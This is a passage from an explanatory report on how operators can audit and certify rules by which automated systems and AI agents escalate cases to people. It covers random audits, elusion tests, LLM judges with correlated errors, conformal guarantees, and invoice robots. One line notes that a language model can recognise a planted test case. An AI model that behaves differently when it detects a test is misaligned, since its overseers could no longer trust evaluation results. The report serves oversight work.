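The most direct method is to have people review a random sample of auto-handled cases. In a sample of 400 out of 8,000, reviewers should find 2.5 missed exceptions on average for A and 12.5 for B. At the $5 per review used for the online shop, this costs $2,000 a week, compared with $10,000 for reviewing the escalated cases.

Suppose the reviewers find three missed exceptions for A and 13 for B. Each one stands for 20 cases, so the estimates are 60 and 260 missed exceptions, and recall is 88% for A and 49% for B. The 95% confidence interval for A is 12 to 174 missed exceptions, or recall of 72% to 97%. For B, it is 139 to 440 missed exceptions, or recall of 36% to 64%. One week's audit is enough to show that A has higher recall than B, but not whether A meets a 90% target. If nothing changed for four weeks and reviewers found 10 missed exceptions for A in 1,600 cases, the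 interval for A's recall would narrow to between 83% and 95%.

An audit that finds no missed exceptions only puts an upper limit on their rate. If 1% of auto-handled cases were missed exceptions, a random sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time. So after a clean sample of 300, an operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This is the rule of three, which estimates the upper limit by dividing three by the number of cases checked. For a clean sample of 1,600 documents, the rule gives a limit of 0.19%. Grossman and Cormack give a slightly higher 0.23%, in line with a two-sided interval.

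A rate below 1% allows up to 80 missed exceptions among 8,000 cases. Recall would still be at least 85% for System A, which caught 450, but could be as low as 20% for a system that caught only 20. A clean sample also isn't rare when a system has a real problem. System A misses 50 exceptions every week, and a random sample of 300 cases would contain none of them about 15% of the time.

Stronger assurance soon requires many more checks. To rule out 50 or more missed exceptions among 8,000 cases, reviewers need to check about 460 at random and find none. To rule out 10 or more, they need to check about 2,070. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, for any procedure, the number of checks has to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the pool divided by the number of misses to be ruled out. This holds even if the procedure can choose each case based on the previous ones and use answers for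 every escalated case.

The usual calculations also require the operator to fix the sample size and the escalation rule beforehand. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance, so an auditor can't keep checking cases and stop when the result looks good. If the operator changes the escalation rule after seeing which cases it missed, they need to draw a new sample to evaluate the revised rule.

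### Looking harder where misses are likely

Most cases in a random sample are obviously fine. Auditors can find more misses by oversampling suspicious cases, provided they know each case's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

Suppose 1,000 of A's auto-handled cases only just passed the threshold, and these include 40 of the 50 missed exceptions. Auditors draw 200 cases from this group and 200 from the other 7,000. Each miss they find in the first group counts as five, because it had a one-in-five chance of selection, and each miss in the second counts as 35, because its chance was one in 35. Auditors should find eight misses in the first group, which makes 40 after weighting. They will usually find none or one in the second, so the total will usually be 40 or 75.

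The estimate's standard error, or typical chance error, is 22 cases with this plan and 31 with a simple random sample of 400. A simple random sample would need about 730 cases to be as precise as this plan. Without the weights, the auditors would take eight misses in 400 cases as a rate of 2% and conclude that A missed 160 exceptions.

The benefit depends on suspecting the right cases. If A's misses were spread evenly over all 8,000 auto-handled cases, the same plan would raise the standard error to 39. The worst mistake is to give cases the system is confident about no chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody sampled. *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Li and Kanoulas, 2020) extends the idea to document searches. Its method updates the chances of selection as reviewers work and uses them to estimate, without bias, how many relevant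 documents remain.

### The elusion test

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions, and software selects which ones people read. In an elusion test, reviewers check a random sample of the documents that the software set aside. Elusion is the share of those set-aside documents that are relevant, so it is 0.6% for A and 3.1% for B.

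Both figures sound small, although B misses half of all exceptions. Grossman and Cormack argue that elusion means nothing by itself. If 1% of documents are relevant, a search that finds none of them has an elusion of just 1%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that, in the terms used here, reads:

miss rate among auto-handled cases = share of exceptions × (1 − recall) / (1 − escalation rate)

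For B this is 5% × 0.5 / 0.8, or 3.1%. If exceptions made up 1% of the queue instead of 5%, a system with B's recall would have a miss rate of 0.6%, the same as A's. Operators should therefore compare miss rates only between systems that work on the same queue and escalate the same share of it.

Lawyers often convert elusion into recall by dividing the number of relevant documents found by the sum of those found and the estimated number missed. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues tested this method in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), using 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit and experienced barristers as reviewers. They compared the elusion test with a broader check, in which an independent reviewer judged samples of both accepted and rejected documents without knowing the earlier decisions. Recall estimates from the elusion test were 16 to 36 percentage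 points higher on five of six topics and 14 points lower on the sixth. On one topic, estimated recall was 94% with the elusion test and 65% with the broader check. Two of the researchers, Grossman and Cormack, own the trademark on one of the competing tools in the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

O'Halloran and colleagues say elusion tests can overestimate recall because the reviewers often know that the sample isn't supposed to contain anything relevant, and because the calculation assumes that every earlier human decision was right. Their results suggest that the reviewers' expectations are only part of the explanation. When an independent reviewer went through the same samples, the recall estimates for three topics were still 93% or higher, while the broader check put recall on those topics between 42% and 69%.

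A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave shows how errors by the first reviewers can inflate a recall estimate. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes the study's test on 45,004 documents from a public archive about opioids. In one of the two reviews, a team of 24 reviewers used a program that learns from people's decisions. According to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for legal-technology specialists, the elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the program reported 100% recall. An expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the reviewers' decisions and estimated recall at 64%. The team had read many of the missed documents and wrongly marked them irrelevant.

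Exceptions can also be missed among escalated cases. If staff mistakenly treat an exception as routine, neither the count of exceptions caught nor the audit of auto-handled cases will include it. Grossman and Cormack recommend drawing separate samples from the items that reviewers accepted, the items they rejected and the items they never saw. They suggest samples of 400, 400 and 1,600, shuffled together so that the new reviewer can't tell which group each item came from. In April 2025, a judge in US litigation over insulin prices ordered a check of this kind after finding that the defendant had not justified its elusion-only plan.

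### Tests on a live queue

An operator can also insert cases with known answers into the queue and count how many the system escalates. If 100 planted exceptions resemble real ones, A should escalate about 90 and B about 50. The 95% interval for A's escalation rate would run from 82% to 95%, which is narrower than the range from auditing 400 auto-handled cases. Planting cases takes little effort because nobody has to search for rare misses, though someone has to write the cases and make sure they don't trigger real payments.

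The accuracy of the result depends on which cases are planted. Most exceptions in a file of past cases are there because the system escalated them, so testing the system on them will make its recall look too high. This is another instance of the selective labels problem. Misses found in audits are a better source. Planted cases also have to look like ordinary ones, especially when the system is a language model that can recognise a test.

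Running the system silently avoids planting anything. Staff decide all 10,000 cases as before, while the system records what it would have done but doesn't act. The operator can then compare the staff's decision with the system's on every case. After one week with 500 exceptions, the 95% interval for A's recall would run from 87% to 92%. The 10,000 reviews would cost $50,000 at $5 each, and the system saves no labour in the meantime. Staff must not see its answers, or they may start to agree with it. Their ordinary decisions are also hurried, so an expert should check a sample of them, including cases where the staff and the system agreed. Silent running is therefore most practical before launch, and an operator can reduce the checking in steps afterwards, as in Utah's staged audits of clinical AI.

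A variant that takes less work is to run a second system in the background on the same cases. Suppose B is live and A runs in the background. If staff also review the cases that only A would escalate, they will find at least the 450 exceptions that A catches. B must then have missed at least 200, so its recall is at most 56%. This method does not detect exceptions that both systems miss.

To check only whether the threshold is in the right place, an operator can send people a random sample of cases from just above it. With a threshold of 75%, for example, the system might send a person one in ten of the cases where its confidence is between 75% and 80%. The person decides these cases before the system acts, so the test also prevents some errors. If the system would have been wrong on more than one in four of them, reviews in this band are worth their cost at the shop's prices, and the threshold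 should go up. But this test can't detect errors that the system makes with 99% confidence, so it can't replace a sample from the whole pool.

### Can an automated judge do the checking?

A language model can read all 8,000 auto-handled cases for much less than people would charge. Suppose it recognises 80% of missed exceptions and wrongly flags 2% of the other cases. For system A, it will flag 40 real misses and 159 cases that were fine. An operator who counted all 199 flags as misses would get about four times the true number, which is 50.

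Prediction-powered inference uses a small human audit to correct the judge. In the form that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, set out, the calculation is:

estimated miss rate = judge's rate on the unaudited cases + (human rate − judge's rate) on the audited cases

Suppose the judge flags 10 of 400 audited cases as missed exceptions, but people find only three in the same 400. The judge's rate is too high by seven in 400, or 1.75 percentage points. Subtracting that from its rate of about 2.49% on the other cases gives a corrected rate of 0.74%, or 59 missed exceptions. The method is unbiased however poor the judge is, as long as the audited cases are a random sample and the human answers are right.

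An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. For A, the judge produces so many false alarms that this formula more than triples the variance compared with ignoring the judge. An improved version gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. In theory, this can't make the estimate worse, but for A, 400 human reviews with the judge give only about the same precision as 470 without it. For B, whose misses are more common, 400 reviews with the same judge give about the same precision as 680 without it. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and not using it below 0.2. This judge's squared correlation is 0.43 on B's cases and 0.16 on A's. A judge of fixed quality is less helpful for counting a system's remaining misses when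 the system is better.

The share of cases on which the judge and humans agree is as misleading here as overall accuracy is for escalation. This judge agrees with humans on about 98% of A's auto-handled cases, but a judge that never flags anything would agree on 99.4%. Dorner and colleagues show more generally that high agreement doesn't guarantee a small bias or a large reduction in the number of human labels needed. They also prove that a judge no more accurate than the system it checks can reduce that number by at most half.

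Using the judge's flags to choose cases for human review can be more efficient. Reviewers could check all 199 cases that the judge flagged for A and a random 201 of the rest, then weight the results. The standard error would fall from 31 cases to about 19, with the same 400 human reviews.

This depends on the judge flagging errors that the system missed. If both models misread the same kind of contract, the judge will approve the cases that an audit is meant to find. Suppose the judge flags none of A's 50 misses but still raises 159 false alarms. Checking all its flags would leave only 241 reviews for the other cases, and reviewers would expect to find 1.5 misses instead of the 2.5 from an ordinary random audit. A random audit of 400 cases also has about an 8% chance of including none of the 50. The audit would then not show that the judge fails to flag misses, and a confidence interval based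 on the variation in the sample would be too narrow.

Shared errors are common among current models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the paper's measure, the three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were less correlated in a larger panel that included weaker models, but that panel's majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of the three.

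Choosing another type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and ordinary language models also made correlated errors. Looking for contradictions does not solve the problem, because a shared error that is internally consistent produces none, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes. The risk is greatest when the judge and the system come from the same family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

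A correction made for one system may be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges with Youden's J, which is zero for a judge that guesses and one for a perfect judge. On the same biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Reusing a correction across the two models made the more accurate model look worse, with apparently high confidence. An operator who compares two systems therefore needs human-checked cases from both. The operator also needs to keep the same judge, because Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that replacing the judge can change the scores even when the answers stay the same.

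### Who decides what was an exception?

Every method so far needs a reference standard, and the reviewers who supply it make mistakes. When misses are rare, even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose reviewers catch every real exception but also wrongly call 1% of A's ordinary cases exceptions. In an audit of 400 cases, they will report, on average, about four false misses and 2.5 real ones. The operator would then estimate A's recall at 78% instead of 90%. A second reviewer can correct most of these false alarms just by checking the six or seven cases the first one reported. The second reviewer also has to check some of the cases the first one passed to find out how many misses the first one overlooked.

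Reviewers should not know what the system did. If they know a case was auto-handled, they may expect it to be fine, and if they see the system's decision, they may simply accept it. Mixing auto-handled and escalated cases and hiding the decisions removes both clues. This takes some preparation, because a note in the file or the order of the cases can reveal what the system did.

Experts also disagree in good faith. Grossman and Cormack cite a comparison in which human reviewers found 25% to 80% of the documents that the reference standard counted as relevant, with an average of 59%. They suggest having two equally qualified teams judge the same sample independently, with one team providing the reference standard and the other serving as a control. If the system agrees with the first team as well as the second team does, its remaining "errors" may be no worse than ordinary differences of opinion.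 For exceptions by comparison, the reviewer's answer can't be the reference standard, because the question is whether the reviewer does better than the system, so the operator needs a third judgement or a later outcome to judge both against.

Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion. A bank can see whether a borrower repaid, and a hospital can see whether a patient came back. But outcomes take months, and some errors never produce one. For example, a customer who gets a refund they weren't entitled to has no reason to tell the shop.

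Judging some cases by outcomes and others by expert review creates a further bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray test. The researchers counted the other 74 as free of clots if none showed up later. A small clot that dissolved by itself would count as a miss if the patient had the X-ray test, but not if the patient was only followed up. An operator who uses expert review for escalated cases and complaints for auto-handled ones has the same problem, and will probably overestimate recall.

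### What complaints and appeals can show

A justified complaint proves that the system missed at least one exception, and it may reveal a kind of error that nobody had thought of. Complaints are also nearly free to collect. They can't give a miss rate, though, because the number of complaints depends on who notices an error, who knows how to complain and who thinks it's worth the trouble. Suppose system A misses 50 exceptions a week and system B misses 250. If customers complain about one in ten of A's misses and one in fifty of B's, the operator will receive five justified complaints a week about each system. The number of complaints may also double because the company made its complaint form easier to find.

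Appeals have the same weakness. If reviewers overturn 80% of appealed decisions, the system may often be wrong, or it may be that only people with strong cases appeal. Published appeal figures in claims handling are ambiguous in the same way. Complaints and appeals will also miss nearly all errors in the customer's favour.

Complaints are still a useful check on the other methods. Each justified complaint about an auto-handled case is an exception the system is known to have missed, so it should be added to the set of planted cases, which over-represents past escalations. If complaints keep revealing a type of error that the random audits have never found, the audit sample may be too small to catch it, or the reviewers may be overlooking it. The operator can find out which by sampling more cases of that type and having someone else review them.

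## How can an operator show that an escalation rule is safe enough to use?

An audit can show that a system misses too many exceptions, but only after the system has made the errors, so an operator needs evidence about a particular escalation rule before launch. The usual approach is to set a limit on the error rate among auto-handled cases, say 5%, and look for the rule that automates the most work while staying under it. The risk–coverage curve gives a candidate, but its error rates come from a sample. A rule with a true error rate of 7% will sometimes show 4% in a sample of 100, and an operator who picks the best of many rules may well choose one whose sample error rate was low by chance.

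### How many checked cases does a rule need?

A pilot sample without errors puts an upper limit on a rule's error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an operator needs an error-free sample of 59 random cases that the rule would not escalate. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 cases would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. With 58 cases, the chance would be 5.1%, so 58 are too few.

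Testing many rules makes a false approval more likely. If 20 rules all had a true error rate of 5%, and each had its own sample of 59 cases, at least one would pass about 63% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false approval by the number of rules. Each of the 20 rules is then allowed a 0.25% chance, which requires 117 error-free cases. Rules can pass with a few errors if the sample is larger.

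| Errors found | Cases needed for one rule | Cases needed for each of 20 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 117 |
| 1 | 93 | 161 |
| 2 | 124 | 199 |

The smallest sample is rarely the best choice, because good rules often fail the test. A rule with a true error rate of 1% has a 55% chance of making no errors in 59 cases, and a 31% chance in 117. If the operator decides in advance to check 124 cases and allow two errors, the same rule passes 87% of the time. The sample must also consist of cases that the rule would automate rather than escalate. If the rule automates a quarter of the queue, the operator needs about 470 pilot cases to get 117 of these.

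*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned this reasoning into a general method. The method assumes that every candidate setting is unsafe and approves only those for which the data contradict that assumption. The paper also describes fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the correction. The operator ranks the rules from most to least promising before seeing any results, then tests each in order at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. Twenty rules then need only 59 error-free cases each, but if the first rule fails, none is approved.

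### Two kinds of guarantee

A related method makes a weaker promise and needs less data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the expected loss on the next case. If the loss is one for an error and zero otherwise, their method picks the least strict threshold at which

(errors + 1) / (checked cases + 1) ≤ limit

With a 5% limit, 19 error-free cases are enough, because 1/20 is 5%. This is fewer than 59 because the operator can claim less afterwards. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected loss is an average over both the new case and the sample used to set the threshold. Some samples will produce a threshold that is too lax, and stricter thresholds from other samples will offset it. In one test on images of gut polyps, the method aimed to miss at most 10% of each polyp's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the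 data, it missed 9.87% on average, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits were above 10%. An operator launches one rule, chosen from one sample, and will usually want the stronger guarantee that this rule is probably under the limit.

Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the rule gets stricter. Errors as a share of all cases meet this condition when the threshold only decides whether to keep an answer, because escalating more cases can't add errors. The error rate among auto-handled cases may not meet it, because escalation also removes correct answers from the total. The choice of measure can change whether a rule passes. When Yan and Guo's largest model automated 80% of decisions, its errors were 4.2% of all decisions but 5.3% of the automated ones, so the rule would pass a 5% limit only on the first measure.

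### From pilot tasks to an approved rule

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, adapt Learn then Test to systems that can attempt a task more than once. In these systems, one model (the generator) proposes an answer, and another (the verifier) gives feedback and a score between zero and one. If the score is too low, the generator revises the answer. An escalation rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of attempts allowed. The system releases the first answer that reaches that score and sends the task to a person if none does.

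The operator first sets the candidate rules, the error limit, the confidence level and the number of expert judgements to collect. For each pilot task, the software draws one of the score thresholds at random and runs the system until an answer passes that threshold or the attempts run out. An expert marks each passing answer right or wrong. Tasks with no passing answer need no expert, but they still count towards the estimate of how much each rule would automate.

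The random draw is there because different thresholds can release different answers to the same question, so a judgement made at one threshold can't generally be reused at another. Judgements can be reused across attempt limits if the threshold stays the same. For example, an answer that first passes on the third attempt would be released under any limit of three or more.

Each rule then gets an exact binomial test. Suppose experts judge 200 answers that a rule would release and find three wrong. If the rule's true error rate were 5%, the chance of three or fewer errors would be 0.9%. Whether that is low enough to approve the rule depends on the correction for testing many rules. Cho and Sun use a weighted version of Holm's method, in which the cutoff starts out strict, each approval loosens it for the remaining rules, and testing stops at the first failure. They give extra weight to rules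 that allow the maximum number of attempts, since these automate the most at any threshold. With three thresholds, a maximum of ten attempts and 90% confidence, a rule that allows all ten is certain to be approved if its test result is 1.1% or lower, so the rule in this example would pass if it allowed ten attempts.

The operator picks the approved rule with the highest estimated automation rate and leaves it unchanged after launch. If no rule is approved, every task goes to a person. At the 90% confidence level, the chance that this procedure selects a rule whose error rate exceeds the limit is at most 10%, even though the operator uses the same pilot data to approve the rules and to choose among them.

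### Why a stricter score can mean more errors

Cho and Sun prove that the simpler method of raising the verifier's threshold to improve the answers can make them worse. In their example of three tasks and three attempts, the answers on the first and third attempts are always right, and those on the second are always wrong. The verifier scores the second answer above the first, so raising the threshold can reject the right first answer and accept the wrong second one.

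| Threshold | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | first answer, right | second answer, wrong | third answer, right | 33% |
| 0.50 | second answer, wrong | second answer, wrong | third answer, right | 67% |
| 0.75 | third answer, right | third answer, right | third answer, right | 0% |

When the threshold is raised from 0.25 to 0.50, the system rejects a correct first answer to task 1 and then releases a wrong one that scores higher. The system automates every task at all three thresholds, so an operator can't detect this error from the automation rate.

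Ordinary conformal risk control doesn't fit such systems for the same reason. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss can rise as the rule gets stricter, their method can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to these losses. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* proves that even for a system that makes one attempt, raising the threshold is certain to help only if no band of scores is more accurate than all the cases above it.

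### The financial question-answering study

Cho and Sun tried their method on 8,495 questions about tables and text in company financial reports. One question asks how fast a division's service sales grew in the year when its product sales were highest. The generator was GPT-5.4-mini and the verifier was a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna. Accuracy rose from 54% on the first attempt to 89% on the tenth, so releasing every final answer would have broken the 5% error limit. Releasing answers after several high scores in a row, with a threshold of 0.90 or 0.95, automated 77% to 87% of the questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong, still above the limit. Requiring perfect scores in a row automated at most 1.3% of the questions.

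The researchers ran their method 30 times at each number of expert judgements and tested the chosen rules on 1,000 questions they had set aside. On average, the method automated 2.50% of questions with 1,000 judgements and 24.17% with 5,000. The error rate among released answers was about 1.2% throughout.

These averages make the improvement look more gradual than it was. With 1,000 judgements, the method approved nothing in 27 of 30 runs. In the other three, it chose a rule that required one perfect score within ten attempts and automated 25% of the test questions. With 5,000 judgements, it chose this same rule in 29 of 30 runs. The extra judgements made it more likely that the operator could show that the rule was safe, but they did not improve the system itself. Only about one judgement in eight concerned this rule, because answers pass the lower thresholds far more often. The 1.2% error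 rate is three errors in 250 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 3.5%, which is still under the limit.

The judgements came from the dataset's answer key, which the researchers corrected with the help of an AI coding tool, rather than from working experts. At the shop's $5 per review, 5,000 expert judgements would cost $25,000. Automating a quarter of the queue saves $1,250 per 1,000 cases, so the savings would cover the pilot after about 20,000 cases, before counting the cost of errors. The approved rule also has low escalation precision. Since about 89% of final answers were right, the system had probably found a correct answer to most of the 750 test questions it escalated.

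A rule that is not approved may still be safe. On a subset of 1,676 harder questions, the same rule had an error rate of 1.5% in the pilot pool, but the method never approved it at the 5% limit, even with 800 judgements. At a 10% limit, it approved the rule in 22 of 30 runs. Fixed-sequence testing can also go wrong on these questions. An operator might start with the rule that looks strictest, which requires a perfect score on the first attempt. That rule released only 32 answers in the pilot pool, two of them wrong, so testing would have stopped before reaching the better rule.

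The number of expert judgements needed depends mainly on the margin between a rule's true error rate and the limit. In a simulation with a 10% limit, a margin of five percentage points required 600 judgements and a margin of one point required 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that halving the margin roughly quadruples the number needed for any method, and that running the system on more tasks without expert judgements can't make up for having too few.

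### Approving the whole system

A limit on errors among auto-handled cases ignores what happens to the cases that people review. READY, a framework from Scale AI, counts both. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, define the reliability of the combined system as:

reliability = share auto-handled × accuracy on those cases + share escalated × reviewer accuracy

The operator sets a target for this number and splits the checked cases in half. On the first half, the operator finds the cheapest rule to run that meets the target, usually the one with the lowest escalation rate. The operator then tests that rule, unchanged, once on the second half. The rule qualifies only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is at or above the target.

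The researchers applied READY to 16 AI systems that audited hospital records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and the rule escalated any verdict whose confidence was below a threshold. There were 750 cases, 375 in each half.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 had to escalate 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. This was mainly because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at distinguishing its right verdicts from its wrong ones. If one right and one wrong verdict are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half.

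The size of this gap depends heavily on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be. No one reviewed the escalated cases, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and they repeated the calculation with other values.

| Assumed reviewer accuracy | GPT-5.4 escalates | Sonnet 5 escalates |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

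With perfect reviewers, the difference almost disappears. The calculation also uses the same reviewer accuracy for every threshold, although escalated cases are likely to be harder than average. To help with this, READY reports the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a chosen rule would still qualify. For the rules chosen assuming 90% reviewer accuracy, that minimum is 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. An operator can compare these figures with its own reviewers' accuracy.

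The result of a comparison at a single target also depends on which confidence values each system uses. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence ranked its verdicts better, but Qwen had to escalate 61.9% of cases and MiniMax 33.9%. Qwen had no threshold close to the target, so it had to use one much stricter than necessary. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

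The held-out test catches rules that appear good enough but aren't. GLM-5.2 escalated 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%, so its rule failed. The researchers had already required each rule to beat the target by five points on the first half, to guard against lucky choices. Across the systems and targets they tried, 95% of rules qualified with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

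READY's target allows far more errors among auto-handled cases than the limit in the financial study does. The reported figures imply that about 16% of the verdicts Sonnet 5 did not escalate were wrong, as were about 22% of GPT-5.4's. Both systems qualified because the assumed reviewers raised the average accuracy. An operator who is responsible for each unreviewed decision should therefore set a separate limit for auto-handled cases.

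### Do the guarantees hold in production?

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind conformal risk control. The checked cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning any order of them is equally likely, and the model must stay fixed. Cho and Sun's method and READY rely on similar conditions.

A change in the mix of cases can break a guarantee even if the system works as before. Suppose a rule is wrong on 1% of the easy cases it keeps and 15% of the hard ones. If 10% of the cases it keeps are hard, its error rate is 2.4%. If the share of hard cases rises to 40%, the error rate becomes 6.6%, which is over a 5% limit. A pilot has the same weakness if it runs in a quiet month or leaves out customers with incomplete files.

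A guarantee also covers only the version that the operator tested. Under READY, a change to the target or to the assumed reviewer accuracy requires only a new calculation, but a material change to the model, its tools or the kind of cases requires running the system again. Many operators rent models that the supplier updates, so they need to know when an update happens. The operator also has to keep auditing auto-handled cases after launch, because conditions can change without notice.

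Experts' mistakes bias a pilot just as they bias an audit. If experts overlook half of all errors, a rule that appears to be wrong 4% of the time is wrong 8% of the time, and no confidence level accounts for this bias.

Evidence from another workload is a poor substitute for a pilot. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested a model that its developer had trained specifically to give calibrated probabilities. On the new workload, these were not consistently better calibrated than an ordinary classifier's scores after the researchers had adjusted them on separate calibration cases. They conclude that operators need to check calibration on the target workload and can't infer it from how a model was trained. A threshold that a supplier has approved using its own test cases needs the same check.

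Even when every assumption holds, the limit applies only to the average error rate. An average of 5% could mean 2% on nine tenths of the auto-handled cases and 32% on the rest, which might come from customers writing in a second language. The operator can test each group separately, but this takes more data. To show with 95% overall confidence that the error rate is below 5% in each of ten groups, the operator would need 104 error-free cases per group using the Bonferroni correction, or 1,040 in total, compared with 59 for a single test of the average.

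The average also treats all errors alike, so a wrongly refused $10 refund counts as much as a $10,000 payment to a fraudster. READY lets an operator add a limit on the average loss in the worst cases, but such a limit is hard to verify because the worst 1% of a 375-case test set is about four cases. For rare and very costly errors, a rule that sends every large payment to a person is easier to defend than an estimate based on four cases.

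## What do software robots and AI agents in offices show?

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that operates office programs as a clerk would. A script, called a robot or bot, signs in to an application, copies a number from one screen, types it into another and clicks "save". Because the robot follows fixed rules, it escalates a case only when something stops it or a rule requires it.

In a system exception, the robot can't carry out a step, for example because a login failed, a program timed out or an update changed the screen. In a business exception, the software works but the case breaks a rule, as when an invoice has no matching purchase order. According to *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022), a robot that meets a business exception on the second item in its queue should log the error, get its programs ready again and move on to the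 third item, leaving the second for a clerk to decide. After a system exception, a robot typically tries the same item again. If that fails too, a support team has to repair the script or login, or a clerk has to do the work by hand.

Operators should count escalations caused by technical failures separately from those caused by unusual cases. If a password expires overnight, the robot will fail on all 500 invoices in the morning's queue, and the escalation rate will reach 100% even though none of the invoices is unusual.

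### One invoice from start to finish

Suppose a supplier emails a scanned invoice for $1,275.25. A text-recognition program reads the supplier's name, the order number and the amount. A software robot then finds the order in the purchasing system, compares the amounts, enters the invoice in the accounts and schedules the payment. If the accounting program is down, the robot raises a system exception. If the order was for $900, the robot raises a business exception, and a clerk receives the invoice with the reason attached.

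Now suppose the program reads an amount of $1,275.25 as $1,276.26. *Automating the audit of electronic invoices with a soft robot* (2024) cites this misreading as an example of the errors that scanned documents cause. A company that requires invoices to match orders to the cent would catch it. But if the company allows a 1% difference for rounding and shipping, the invoice passes, because the error is only 0.08%. The robot pays $1.01 too much, records the invoice as processed and raises no exception, so this silent failure appears as a success in the robot's own reports. If the misread digit were in the invoice number instead, the robot might not recognise a second copy of the invoice, and the company could pay the whole amount twice.

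The hospital in that study, Chi Mei Medical Center, avoided misread scans by having its robot import electronic invoice data. This removes one source of silent failures, but the robot would still copy a wrong amount entered by the supplier.

### What companies and researchers count

Industry surveys of invoice processing report the exceptions that the process caught. *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026), a survey report by the analyst firm Ardent Partners, gives an average invoice exception rate of 18.4%. The rate at "best-in-class" companies, the 20% with the lowest costs and shortest processing times, is 47% lower than at the others. If 18.4% is a simple average across companies, the rates are about 11% for the best-in-class companies and 20% for the others.

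Neither figure includes missed exceptions, so a low exception rate may mean that suppliers send clean invoices or that the company's checks let more errors through. Widening the permitted difference from 1% to 5% would cut the exception rate, the cost per invoice and the processing time, and would help the company qualify as best-in-class.

*Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (Průcha, 2023) reports that companies have mostly judged robots by working hours saved and return on investment. The study covers 12 working robots, ten in banking and two in human resources, with success rates between 5% and 100%. Most were newly launched and had known problems, so the range isn't typical. Robots with more variable processing times had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.91), which could help a company find the robots that keep failing.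 However, a robot counts as successful if it processed the case, and it takes as long to type a wrong amount as a right one, so neither success rates nor processing times would reveal a misread invoice.

Some case studies measure accuracy. *Optimizing Structured Data Processing through Robotic Process Automation* (2024) compared a robot with manual work on five tasks. The robot was 100% accurate on all five, while people scored between 80% and 98%. That result is plausible for structured data, because a robot copies exactly what it receives, but the comparison shows little about what happens when the data are already wrong.

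*Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (2024) describes a harder case from an interview with a manager at a large company. The company's invoice robot was only 60% accurate after launch and took six months to reach 95%. Five people working with the robot could then do what had taken 20. A wrong invoice cost the company tens of thousands of dollars, so it assigned two people to monitor the robot and inspect its output. At $10,000 per error and 95% accuracy, an unchecked invoice would lose the company $500 on average. By the cost rule, a check that reliably found these errors would be worth up to that much per invoice.

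### What government auditors found

US inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, have examined two software robot programmes. They did not estimate missed exceptions, but in both programmes they found gaps in the monitoring that might have revealed errors.

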